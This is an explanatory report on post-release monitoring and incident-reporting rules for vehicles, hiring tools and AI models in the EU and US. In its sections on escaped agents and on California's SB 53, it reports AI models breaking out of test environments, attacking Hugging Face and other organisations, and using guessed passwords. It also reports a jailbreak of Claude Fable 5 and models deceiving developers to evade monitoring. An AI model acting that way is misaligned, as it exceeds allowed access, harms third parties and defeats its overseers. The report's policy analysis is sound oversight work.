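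In June 2021, NHTSA used its existing powers to order more than 100 companies to report certain crashes. The order covered driverless systems and driver-assistance systems that steer and control speed while a person supervises. A crash counted if the system had been in use during the 30 seconds before impact, so a company couldn't leave out a crash because the software had handed back control at the last moment. Companies had to report the most serious crashes within one day of learning of them.

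The agency published its first results a year later. In about ten months, companies had reported 392 crashes involving driver-assistance systems, 273 of them in Teslas, and another 130 involving driverless systems. These counts could not show which system was safest, because Tesla had far more cars with driver assistance on the road than most competitors, and its cars automatically sent the company crash data. A carmaker without that connection might never learn that its system had been in use during a crash.

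Tesla's automatically collected crash data also had gaps. When NHTSA closed an investigation of Tesla's Autopilot in April 2024, it noted that Tesla mostly received data on crashes in which an airbag or similar device had gone off, and that airbags deploy in only about 18% of crashes that US police record. NHTSA had reviewed 956 crashes and found at least 13 fatal ones in which drivers' foreseeable misuse of the system had apparently played a part. Tesla had recalled about 2 million cars in December 2023 to add stronger warnings for inattentive drivers, and NHTSA opened a new inquiry into whether the change was adequate.

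The order also helped a company make a case for its own safety. Kusano and colleagues (2025), most of them at the driverless taxi company Waymo, used its reported crashes over 56.7 million miles to estimate that its cars had about 85% fewer crashes with serious injuries than human drivers would have had over the same distance. The researchers had an interest in the result, but outsiders could check the crashes against the public reports. Waymo supplied the mileage, because the order did not require companies to report it.

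### The Cruise case and the narrower order

On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The taxi hit her and stopped, then dragged her about 20 feet as it tried to pull over. Cruise's first written reports to NHTSA left out the dragging.

California's vehicle regulator said it learned about the dragging from another government agency. It obtained the full video and suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October. Cruise recalled the software in all 950 of its cars the next month. In 2024 it agreed to pay a $1.5 million penalty to NHTSA and a $500,000 criminal fine for submitting a false report. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business that December.

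The decisive evidence of the omission came from a video rather than from the reporting order. But Cruise had a legal duty to describe the crash accurately, so it faced consequences for leaving out the worst part. Under a voluntary scheme, it might have faced only embarrassment.

NHTSA narrowed the order in June 2025, saying it wanted to remove unnecessary burdens. Companies now had five days to report serious crashes. They no longer had to report a driver-assistance crash just because a vehicle needed towing, and they had to report minor driverless crashes only if property damage exceeded $1,000. Dropping the smallest collisions probably loses little information about deaths. But tow-away crashes are much more common than fatal ones, so they can reveal a pattern sooner. The change also makes trends harder to read, because reports could fall after June 2025 even if crashes did not.

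The narrower order was still in force in early 2026, but it required reports only of crashes. Cameras on school buses in Austin, Texas, had recorded Waymo cars illegally passing buses that had stopped for children. No car had hit a child in these cases, so the order would not have required a report. Waymo recalled its software in December 2025, and the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates accidents, opened its own inquiry in January 2026.

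### New York City's hiring audits

New York City has enforced a law on automated hiring tools since July 2023. An employer may use such a tool to screen candidates only if an independent auditor has checked it for bias within the past year. The employer must also publish a summary of the results and tell candidates that it uses the tool.

For each group, the auditor calculates an "impact ratio", which is the group's selection rate divided by the highest rate for any group. If a tool advances 40% of men and 30% of women, the ratio for women is 0.75. US regulators have long treated a ratio below 0.8 as a warning sign of discrimination, but the city's law sets no minimum. The law covers sex, race and ethnicity, but not age or disability. Auditors can use data pooled from several employers, so the published ratio may not reflect the selection rates at the company where someone applied.

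Few employers published anything. In *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright, Muenster and colleagues had 155 student investigators search the websites of 391 employers. They found that 18 employers (4.6%) had posted audit reports and 13 had posted notices to candidates. Some of the others may not have had to publish anything, either because they didn't use AI or because the city's rules cover only tools that largely determine the decision. An employer can conclude that its managers still have the final say and publish nothing, and outsiders can't tell whether it is exempt or breaking the law.

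Employers also have an incentive not to disclose their results. A poor ratio could help a rejected candidate sue for discrimination, while the penalty for not disclosing starts at $500 and rises to at most $1,500 per violation. Penalties can accumulate daily, but only if the city finds the violation.

The New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, reported in December 2025 that the city rarely checked whether companies were complying. The department responsible for enforcement had received only two complaints about hiring tools in about two years. When the comptroller's staff made test calls to the city's helpline, operators misdirected three-quarters of them. The department had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, but the comptroller's auditors found at least 17 possible cases among the same companies. Relying on complaints was likely to fail because rejected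 candidates seldom know that software made the decision, and are even less likely to know how it treated other candidates.

### What separates the useful rules from the others

The crash order worked best because its trigger, whether a crash happened within 30 seconds of the system's use, left companies little room for judgement. By contrast, an employer in New York decides for itself whether its tool falls under the law, and a device manufacturer often has to judge whether a wrong result counts as a malfunction. People can conclude less from a missing report when the duty to file it depends more on the judgement of the company it would harm.

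A second source of evidence mattered almost as much. Officials could compare Cruise's account with a video, and the comptroller could repeat the city's review. MAUDE reports are often very hard to check against other evidence because they give no location and name no professional. Rules also need an agency with the staff and the will to make such comparisons. New York City barely enforced its law, even though the law's requirements look demanding.

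None of the three rules requires companies to report how much people use their systems. Researchers could calculate a crash rate for Waymo because it published its mileage, but without usage figures nobody can calculate a failure rate from MAUDE's 943 reports. Reporting usage would probably cost a company little, since most already track it.

The comparison is limited because crashes are sudden and visible, and often leave damaged cars and police records. A biased rejection or a slightly less accurate scan leaves no such trace, so even a well-designed reporting duty would miss many of them. To find these harms, someone has to test the system or measure its results across many people, and a rule has to specify who must do it.

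## What does the European Union require after release?

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 requires providers of high-risk AI systems to measure how those systems perform after release. But in July 2026, lawmakers postponed the core of the high-risk rules, so in practice no company has to do this monitoring yet. Separate duties for the most capable general-purpose models already apply, and the European Commission, the EU's executive, has had the power to enforce them since August.

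### From a monitoring plan to a recall

Suppose a company sells software that ranks job applicants. The software would normally count as high-risk because Annex III of the Act lists recruitment as a sensitive area, along with education, credit and policing.

Under Article 72, the company needs a post-market monitoring plan before it sells the software, because the plan is part of the technical documentation. Once employers are using the software, the company must keep collecting and analysing performance data, in proportion to the risks, to check whether the software still meets the Act's requirements, for instance on accuracy. The company could compare the shares of men and women that the software recommends each month, but the Act doesn't prescribe a measure, a sample size or a frequency, and it doesn't require the company to publish its results.

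Article 73 requires the company to report serious incidents to the authority in the country where they happened. An incident is serious if the system directly or indirectly led to a death; serious harm to health, property or the environment; a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; or a breach of EU laws that protect fundamental rights. Software that rejected women because of their sex could count as such a breach. The company must report once it has established that its system caused the incident, or that there is a reasonable likelihood it did, and no later than 15 days after learning of the incident. The limit is 10 days for a death, and two days for disrupted infrastructure or an infringement that harms people in several countries. The company can send an incomplete report and complete it later.

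This trigger leaves more to the company's judgement than the US crash order does, because a software company may not learn that its rankings are biased unless it checks for bias.

The employer, as deployer, has its own duties under Article 26. It must follow the instructions, assign a competent person to oversee the software, keep the automatic logs for at least six months and pass relevant information to the provider. If it has reason to believe the software endangers health, safety or fundamental rights, it must stop using it and alert the provider and the authority. After a serious incident, it must tell the provider immediately and then the authority.

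The authority has seven days from the provider's report to take appropriate measures. It can demand documents, training data and test data, and can ask for the source code if other checks aren't enough. If it finds the software presents a risk, it can order the company to correct, withdraw or recall it within 15 working days at most. If the company doesn't comply, the authority can ban the software from the national market. For a large company, fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

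Makers of AI medical devices already report deaths and injuries under the EU's device rules, so the AI Act requires them to report only breaches of fundamental rights.

### Duties for the most capable models

The Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its developer used more than 10²⁵ calculations to train it. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* includes chemical and biological incidents, cyberattacks and loss of control over a model among its examples of such risks. Article 55 requires providers to test these models, including by simulating attacks on them, to assess and reduce the risks, and to protect the models against theft. Providers must also report serious incidents without undue delay to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises them. These duties apply even if nobody uses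 the model in a high-risk area.

Much of the detail is in a voluntary Code of Practice, published in July 2025, which companies can sign to show how they comply. Signatories promise to keep monitoring their models after release, to give independent evaluators free access, and to update the safety reports on their most capable models at least every six months. The Code's deadlines for incident reports are similar to those for high-risk systems, with an added five-day limit for serious cybersecurity breaches.

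According to the European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), the Code also requires signatories to make people inside the company responsible for overseeing risks, owning them, supporting and monitoring the work, and providing assurance. Signatories must give these people enough staff, money, information and computing power. This rule might help where software detects a danger but nobody acts, as Adam Raine's parents allege happened at OpenAI. But it might not cover a case like his, because the Code concentrates on large-scale harm.

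Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI have signed the Code, according to Soares (2026), in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*. xAI signed only its safety and security chapter. Meta has not signed, but Article 55 still applies to any model with systemic risk that it offers in the EU.

These duties began in August 2025, but the Commission could enforce them only from 2 August 2026. It can now demand information, run its own evaluation of a model, order a company to restrict, withdraw or recall the model, and fine the company up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* (2026) reproduces the detailed rules on how companies must give access to a model and how the Commission selects independent experts.

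A company can also break the law by obstructing the Commission. Elisabetta Righini, a lawyer at Sidley Austin, told The Next Web that refusing a request for information or blocking an evaluation "is finable on its own". The possibility of a fine could make access quicker than it was before August. The EU spent months asking to see Anthropic's Mythos model before the company agreed in June.

The AI Office may not have enough people to use these powers often. Soares reports that it had 145 staff in July, including 34 in the regulation and compliance team and 38 in the AI safety team. The Commission has asked for 38 more, but the EU has to approve them in its 2027 budget. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, a nonprofit that had urged the Commission to use its powers early, wants the office to concentrate on the few companies with the most capable models. That seems sensible, given how little New York City's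 hiring law achieved without enforcement.

### What the Digital Omnibus changed

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the high-risk rules a few days before many of them were due to apply. The rules for Annex III areas, such as recruitment, moved from August 2026 to 2 December 2027. Those for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices and lifts, moved from August 2027 to 2 August 2028. The Commission had proposed linking the start to the completion of technical standards, with these dates as the latest allowed. The final law fixes the dates instead, so companies can plan for them.

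The Act's monitoring and incident duties, in Articles 72 and 73, have formally applied since 2 August 2026. The operative text, which the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reproduces, postpones only Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III, and these articles are in Chapter IX. But they bind only providers of high-risk systems, and the rules that determine which systems are high-risk are in the postponed part. On a plain reading, the duties therefore bind nobody until those rules apply. This may explain why some summaries give 2026 as the duties' starting date and others give 2027 or 2028.

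| Type of AI | When the duties to monitor and report incidents take effect |
|---|---|
| High-risk systems in Annex III areas | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk AI in regulated products such as medical devices | 2 August 2028 |
| High-risk AI in machinery | By 2 August 2028, under separate machinery rules |
| High-risk systems already on sale before their rules start | Only after a significant change in design |
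| Older high-risk systems intended for public authorities | 2 August 2030 at the latest |
| General-purpose models with systemic risk | Under Article 55 since August 2025, with enforcement since August 2026 |

The exemption for older systems could become a serious gap. If the recruitment company sells its first copy in November 2027, it can keep selling the same design for years without taking on the new duties. The law is more lenient on unchanged designs, but drift can make an unchanged system less accurate when the applicants or the jobs change.

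The Omnibus kept the duty to have a monitoring plan. The original Act told the Commission to adopt a binding template for these plans by February 2026, but the Omnibus instead requires guidance with a voluntary template by 2 September 2027, three months before the first high-risk rules start. The official reason is that companies should be able to tailor monitoring to their own organisation. That is reasonable for very different products, but it may leave authorities with plans that are hard to compare. Requiring every plan to include a few measures, such as the number of users and the number of confirmed failures, would have left companies free to choose the rest.

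Lawmakers gave two main reasons for the delay. The standards that tell companies how to comply were late, and so were the national authorities that would supervise them. Lawmakers also argued that keeping the 2026 date would raise costs too much. Late standards are a good reason to postpone detailed requirements for data or accuracy, but a weaker reason to postpone incident reports, because a company doesn't need a technical standard to report a death. It does need an authority to report to and a clear rule on whether its system counts as high-risk.

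Business groups wanted more time, and in July 2025 the heads of more than 40 European companies, including Airbus and ASML, asked for a two-year pause. Bertelsmann Stiftung's *Simplifying European AI Regulation*, which draws on 15 interviews and a workshop with companies and civil society groups, found significant hurdles in putting the Act into practice. The study is too small to show how common or expensive those hurdles are.

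In November 2025, 127 civil society organisations warned that the Commission's wider package of proposed digital reforms would be the largest rollback of digital rights in the EU's history. Lawmakers later softened some of the proposals. For example, the Commission wanted to stop requiring companies to register systems that fall in a high-risk area but that the companies judge to pose no significant risk. The final law keeps a shorter form of registration, which lets authorities see who has claimed the exception.

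Under the Omnibus, the AI Office now also supervises, with some exceptions, systems that a company builds on its own model, such as ChatGPT, and AI within very large online platforms, such as Grok on X. Once the high-risk rules start, providers of these systems will report serious incidents to the AI Office instead of a national authority. The office can inspect their premises in the EU and fine them for each day they fail to comply. A national authority would still supervise the recruitment company if the company rented its model from another developer.

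### The ban on "nudifier" tools

When lawmakers postponed other rules, they also banned AI systems that make realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material. The ban took effect on 2 December 2026, almost a year after Grok flooded X with sexualised images. The European Union describes these images as a form of sexual violence, particularly against women.

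A provider breaks the ban if the purpose of its system is to make such images. It also breaks the ban if people can foreseeably and repeatedly get such images from the system and the provider lacks adequate safeguards. The safeguards must include a way to correct misuse that the provider has observed or others have reported. The ban therefore creates a continuing duty after release, even for systems that are not high-risk. Lawmakers accepted that developers of open-weight models can do less to correct misuse.

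For adults, the ban would apply to realistic images that show intimate parts, such as exposed breasts or genitals, or sexually explicit activity. Images of people in bikinis, which were common among Grok's posts in the scandal, can fall outside this definition. A separate, broader definition applies to sexual images of children.

A tester who gets an AI system to produce child sexual abuse material when checking its safeguards may be committing a crime. The Omnibus allows such tests where national law provides a defence for them. A company that operates in several countries may therefore need to check where it can lawfully test its own safeguards.

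### The agents that escaped

The first major test of the Commission's new powers involves AI agents that caused harm before release. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Anthropic reported that a Claude model had reached the internet during testing and attacked three organisations, according to *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026).

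In another case, Google said in September that one of its Gemini models had entered the systems of three companies during a security test, after guessing passwords that it treated as permitted. *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026) also describes an incident in May in which OpenAI models left a test environment and interacted with RubyGems, a service for sharing software. The Commission has acknowledged that OpenAI failed to submit the report that the Act required on this incident. Even a company under close public scrutiny can miss a required report, and outsiders would find it hard to tell how many others are missing.

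The Commission began with informal talks, and by 31 July it was discussing the incidents with OpenAI and Anthropic, according to Foo's *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*. In August it used its new powers for the first time, asking leading developers about security and copyright, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. The questions also covered access for outside testers and monitoring after release.

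By mid-October the AI Office had sent requests to OpenAI and Anthropic about the summer's incidents because it found the documents they had volunteered insufficient. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge of technology, told the Act's scientific advisers that the first requests to leading developers covered whether models run in environments they can't break out of. The advisers worried that many incidents might go unreported.

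Formal investigations could open in December 2026 or slip to January, according to a Bloomberg report of 4 December that Stanciuc summarises. The Commission said only that it had requested information and was assessing the replies. It had not found that either company broke the law.

Some critics think this is too slow. The Digital SME Alliance, which represents smaller technology companies in Europe, complained in July that the EU had said nothing about the Hugging Face attack. Brando Benifei, who led the European Parliament's negotiations on the Act, thinks the powers are adequate but the AI Office needs more political backing, money and expertise. The Commission also faces pressure from the US government. After it announced an €890 million fine for Google in July under a different law, President Trump warned that the EU would pay "a very big price".

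### Does the Act cover failures during testing?

The Act exempts research, testing and development on a model before its provider places it on the market or puts it into service. The OpenAI and Anthropic incidents happened during such tests, so lawyers disagree about whether the Commission can punish either company for them, as Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported.

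Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, told Euronews that the Act "very clearly doesn't apply to the development and testing activity". Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which summarises the interview, reports his further view that it would be a stretch to say a company put an agent into service when the agent escaped from a test. An unnamed Commission official replied that the Commission would not police testing, but that the Act becomes enforceable if a model escapes and affects the EU market. Hugging Face has customers in that market. The Commission compares the situation to a virus escaping from a laboratory.

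The Commission took a broader position when it told Soares that the duty to assess and reduce systemic risks runs from the start of a model's main training until its retirement. Bloomberg's sources suggested another possible argument, that the incidents show a failure to assess risks during internal research.

The exemption's wording supports Scannell's position, at least for a model that its developer has never released. The Act excludes "testing in real world conditions" from the exemption, but it defines this as a trial of a system for its intended purpose, and nobody intended these agents to break into other companies. The Commission can point to a different provision, which requires a developer to notify it within two weeks of learning that a model will cross the computing threshold for systemic risk. A developer can learn this before training ends, so some duties seem to begin before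 release, although this doesn't prove that all the others do.

Gianmarco Gori, a researcher at Vrije Universiteit Brussel, attributes the difficulty to the Act's origin as a product law, built around the moment when a company puts something on the market. He also mentions that the EU's product liability rules let a manufacturer argue that it lost control of a product against its will. He asks whether such a defence should be enough for AI, or whether regulators should examine what the company did to prevent the escape.

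Even if the Commission wins this argument, some of its strongest powers will be poorly suited to the problem. It can order a company to withdraw a model from the market, but this doesn't help with a model that hasn't been released. Harshvardhan Pandit, a researcher at Trinity College Dublin, points out that a company can shut down one model and continue with another. He suggests checking whether OpenAI and Anthropic kept the promises they made in the Code, and possibly restricting a model's internet access until its developer has fixed the safety problems.

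## What has the United States built, dropped or proposed?

Congress has not passed a general law on AI safety. Federal officials have relied on presidential orders, voluntary agreements and laws written for other purposes, while several states have passed their own rules. Most federal work concerns the weeks before a model's release, but in June 2026 the government made a company take two released models offline.

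| Measure | Does it reach AI after release? | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14110 (2023) | Barely: it planned a register of clinical errors | Revoked January 2025 |
| Memorandum M-25-21 (2025) | Yes, but only for AI that federal agencies use | In force |
| Executive Order 14409 (2026) and its testing framework | No: early access before release | In force, voluntary |
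| Export controls | Yes: officials can restrict access to a released model | Imposed and lifted on two Claude models in June 2026 |
| White House accord with six companies (2026) | Possibly: depends on what the auditors examine | Voluntary, first deadlines on 31 December |
| Federal Trade Commission inquiry | Yes, if a company deceived or unfairly harmed consumers | Under way |
| California's SB 1047 | Yes: yearly audits and incident reports | Vetoed 2024 |
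| California's SB 53 | Yes: reports of the gravest incidents | In force since January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | Yes: similar reports, with a shorter deadline | Starts January 2027 |
| Colorado's AI Act | Yes: originally yearly reviews for discrimination | Delayed, then narrowed |
| Great American AI Act | Yes: audits twice a year | Draft |
| FRONTIER Act | Yes: audits, incident reports and continuing assessments | Introduced, not passed |

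### What ended with the 2023 order

President Joe Biden's Executive Order 14110, signed in October 2023, required companies to tell the government when they trained a model with more than 10²⁶ calculations, ten times the EU's threshold for systemic risk. They also had to share the results of tests in which people tried to make the model do harm. Biden relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the government demand information from industry for national defence. In September 2024 the Commerce Department proposed a rule that would have made these reports quarterly, but never finalized it.

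These duties mostly concerned training, security and test results, so a company could have met them without checking how people used its chatbot. The order's healthcare provisions came closer to post-market review. They directed the health department to develop a common way of recording clinical errors caused by AI, with a central register for incidents that harmed patients. The register might have filled some of the gaps in the FDA's reports on medical devices.

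President Donald Trump revoked Biden's order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. Companies no longer had to hand over their test results, and no compulsory scheme replaced that requirement. Biden's order had not created a working system for monitoring private companies' AI after release, so the country did not lose one. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes an apparent shift since the revocation from AI safety, such as whether a model acts on human values, to AI security, such as protecting systems from cyberattacks.

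### A testing centre that publishes less

The AI Safety Institute, which the Biden administration had set up within NIST, continued under another name. In August 2024, it had signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic that gave it access to major new models before and after public release. The Congressional Research Service notes that these agreements left out some frontier developers and did not require anyone to publish the results.

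In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and told it to focus on voluntary standards and national security. It continued testing, and that September it published an evaluation of models the Chinese developer DeepSeek had already released. Agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were on average 12 times more likely than agents built on leading US models to follow malicious instructions planted in material they encountered. CAISI needed no permission from DeepSeek for this post-deployment testing because anyone could download the models' weights.

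CAISI also produced NIST's map of monitoring in March 2026. Three months later, administration officials reportedly told it to stop publishing its evaluations, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #75*. When Anthropic announced new safeguards at the end of June, it wrote that CAISI researchers had tested them and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. Without a published evaluation, customers have only Anthropic's summary of what CAISI concluded.

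### Rules for the government's own AI

Memorandum M-25-21, which the White House budget office issued in April 2025, requires federal agencies to monitor the "high-impact" AI they use, meaning systems whose output is a main basis for decisions with serious effects on people's rights, safety or access to services. For example, an agency that uses software to flag benefit claims as possible fraud must test the software before use, then watch for falling performance and unexpected harm, train the staff who rely on it, and give claimants a way to appeal. Agencies had a year to comply, after which they were supposed to stop using any high-impact system that did not meet the requirements.

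The memorandum replaced one from 2024 with similar duties, so these requirements to monitor AI after release continued under the new president. It has two large exceptions. An agency's own chief AI officer can waive the requirements for a particular system, and the memorandum does not cover national security systems. It puts no direct duty on companies that sell AI to the public, although an agency could require monitoring in its contracts.

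### Thirty days of early access

In June 2026, the administration issued Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), which directs security agencies to build a classified test of how well AI models can carry out cyberattacks. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which gathers intelligence and protects government networks, then decides whether a model is capable enough to count as a "covered frontier model".

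A developer that chooses to take part gives the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before sharing it with "trusted partners", such as companies that run critical infrastructure. The order states that nothing in this section authorises compulsory licensing or approval of new models.

The arrangement does not include retesting after release. If a developer gave a covered model new tools two months after launch, the order would not require anyone to check it again. The order does set up a clearinghouse for finding and fixing security flaws in software, but the clearinghouse does not collect reports about AI systems that misbehave.

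The Congressional Research Service sees further gaps in the early access. Major developers could decline to take part, the definition of a covered model could be too narrow, and 30 days may not be long enough to identify the risks. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) adds that the NSA director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, so no outside expert can catch a mistake. There is a case for keeping the test secret, since developers could use a published threshold to stay just below it. The federation proposes that federally funded research centres assess the standard. These centres already do classified work, so they could check it without revealing the test.

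Officials finished the voluntary framework by 3 August but gave no details, CBS News reported in *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. The next day they went through it with representatives of more than ten companies at a closed meeting. Only those companies would see the details, and the framework left out open-weight models, according to 高 (2026) in the Chinese business outlet Yicai's article *白宫召集AI巨头闭门会，美版AI模型监管框架确定了？*. That omission is hard to justify on safety grounds, since nobody can withdraw an open-weight model after publication. The White House still had not released the framework on 10 September, CBS News reported in *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

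### Taking a released model offline

The government's strongest intervention came ten days after Trump signed the order. On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public and gave a few trusted organisations Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards. Amazon researchers then bypassed Fable's safeguards and got it to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit one.

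On 12 June the government ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals, including those living in the US. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it suspended both models for everyone.

The government has not published the order. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* considers the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 the order's most likely legal basis. Under that law, the Commerce Department can privately notify a company by letter that it needs a licence for an activity that may contribute to weapons of mass destruction. The department has often sent such letters to exporters of computer chips, but no earlier letter was as broad as this one.

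Anthropic argued that the danger was small. Its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that every other model the company tried, including the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same demonstration. Anthropic still trained a new filter, which blocked the reported technique more than 99% of the time but also blocked more of programmers' harmless requests. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable returned the next day. In exchange, Anthropic agreed to search for security problems itself, contribute to standards for later models and tell officials about malicious use, according to The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*.

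Anthropic had an obvious interest in playing down the flaw. The Center for AI Safety notes that the company had judged the version without strict safeguards too risky for general release, so safeguards that were easy to defeat could create the same risk. Anthropic's comparison with weaker models answers this well if it is accurate, because a technique that gives attackers nothing new poses little threat. But outsiders can't settle the matter while the order and the evidence behind it remain secret.

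The episode resembles a product recall in some ways. An outside tester found a fault, officials acted within three days of release, the company made a correction, and the product came back. But a recall under the FDA or the car safety agency comes with a public notice of what went wrong, whereas Fable's users learned about the order from Anthropic. The legal tool is also narrow. It was available because the worry was foreign access to dangerous capabilities, and it would be no use against a chatbot that flattered vulnerable users or gave wrong medical advice.

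Officials also intervened before a release. 高 reports that at the end of June the government got OpenAI to limit the first release of its GPT-5.6 models to trusted partners, with officials approving access case by case. Five Democratic senators later wrote to the White House asking what standards it applied. Jessica Ji, an analyst at Georgetown University, called the system "soft compliance" because a company can't really refuse once the White House decides that its model is a security risk. Just Security warns that without broader safety rules, the Commerce Department may have only private, one-off orders to use.

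### Auditors by the end of the year

On 29 September 2026, Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which now owns xAI, signed a safety accord. Each company promised internal controls, an independent external auditor to assess whether those controls work, and a board committee to review the findings. Trump called the accord "morally binding" (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*). The text leaves open the possibility that these steps could later become law.

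Days later Trump announced a task force called the Super Intelligence Force. Its leaders include the director of national intelligence and the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (Ruberry, *Trump unveils AI task force*, 2026). It has 120 days to report on AI's risks and opportunities (AFP, *White House AI Task Force Will Prevent 'Overregulation'*, 2026), so its report should be due around the start of February 2027.

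The accord had no deadlines until the task force, chaired by Director of National Intelligence Jay Clayton, agreed on some with the companies. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) lists them. By 31 December, each company is to form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. By 31 January 2027, each is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and aim to convene an independent board committee.

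Whether these audits will cover released systems depends on the controls the companies write. Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that the controls include monitoring what models can do. An auditor can check whether a company keeps a promise to review a sample of real conversations every week, but if the company promises only to run tests before launch, the audit may reveal little about what happens to users. Stan notes that the auditors have no set finish date, and none of the deadlines requires a company to publish what they find. New York City's hiring law shows how little an audit rule can achieve, even one with fines, when nobody enforces publication.

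The accord still goes further than earlier federal policy under Trump in one respect, because it commits all six companies to outside checks of their controls. The six include Meta, which had refused to sign the EU's code of practice. The value of this commitment should become clearer in January, when outsiders can see which auditors the companies hired and what they asked them to examine.

### The Federal Trade Commission's inquiry

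The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can investigate a released product without a new AI law. Its founding statute lets it act against deceptive business practices, such as a false safety claim that matters to customers. It can also act against unfair practices, which cause substantial harm that consumers can't reasonably avoid and that isn't outweighed by benefits to them or to competition. If an update made a chatbot tell patients to stop taking their medicine, the FTC could compare the developer's public promises with its internal test results.

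The commission has already used this power against poor monitoring. In 2023 it accused the pharmacy chain Rite Aid of using facial recognition that wrongly identified customers as shoplifters, and of failing to test or monitor the system's accuracy after introducing it. The settlement banned the chain from using such technology for five years. In September 2025 the FTC also ordered seven companies, including OpenAI and Meta, to explain how they test and monitor companion chatbots for harm to children before and after release.

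The FTC's largest AI inquiry so far became public in October 2026. The agency confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI over possible violations of consumer protection law, as CBS News reported in *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*. The agency reportedly asked for documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy. Later that month, Axios reported in *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* that the agency also wanted testimony from Anthropic executives and had sent similar demands to people at other AI companies.

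A subpoena can uncover things that no voluntary accord would reveal, such as a warning that managers ignored. If the FTC finds a violation, it can seek a settlement that requires years of outside assessments, as it has often done in privacy cases. But an investigation starts after something has gone wrong and can take years, and the FTC has no general duty to test AI products. It usually can't fine a company for a first violation of the general ban on unfair and deceptive practices, though it can seek penalties if the company later breaks a settlement.

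The FTC's willingness to act also depends on politics. In July 2025 the White House told the agency to review past orders that might burden AI innovation, and that December the FTC cancelled a 2024 settlement with Rytr, a company whose AI tool could write fake customer reviews. The FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, is also a vice chair of the task force that negotiates voluntary deadlines with Anthropic and OpenAI while his agency investigates both companies. Holding both roles could help him turn what investigators learn into better standards, or give him a reason to prefer a friendly settlement.

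### What the states require

California came close to adopting a much stricter law, SB 1047, in 2024. It would have covered models that cost more than $100 million and used more than 10²⁶ calculations to train. Their developers would have needed a yearly independent audit from 2026. They would also have had to report safety incidents to the state's attorney general within 72 hours and be able to shut down every copy of a model they controlled.

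Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill that September. He objected that it singled out large models whether or not they were used in risky settings, and that smaller models might be just as dangerous. That is a fair criticism of a size threshold, but it supports checking more systems in use, not fewer. In June 2025, an expert group he convened after the veto recommended that California collect reports of harmful events after AI systems are released.

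California enacted a milder law, SB 53, in September 2025. Large frontier developers, those with more than $500 million in yearly revenue, must publish a safety framework and follow it. Developers must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's emergency services office within 15 days, or within 24 hours if the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The office also takes reports from the public. The law dropped the independent audits and the shutdown requirement but kept incident reporting and protection for employees who raise concerns.

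The definition of an incident excludes most of the harms that ordinary users have suffered. It covers harm from a catastrophic risk, which the law limits to events that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. It also covers injuries caused by the theft of a model or a loss of control over it, and some cases in which a model deceives its developer to escape monitoring. A chatbot's part in one teenager's suicide would normally not count. OpenAI's July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, which apparently injured nobody, might count only if the model had deceived OpenAI in a way that showed an increased catastrophic risk.

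SB 53 is clearer than the EU's AI Act about models that a company uses only internally. Large developers must regularly send summaries of the catastrophic risks from such use to the state. But the maximum fine is small, at $1 million per violation, which is 0.2% of revenue for the smallest company that counts as large. The EU can fine the provider of a general-purpose model up to 3% of revenue.

Another California law, SB 243, covers some of the harm that SB 53 leaves out. It requires operators of companion chatbots to have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts. From July 2027, they must also report each year how many times they referred users to crisis services. This count could reveal a sudden change after an update, but it won't include conversations in which a chatbot should have made a referral and didn't.

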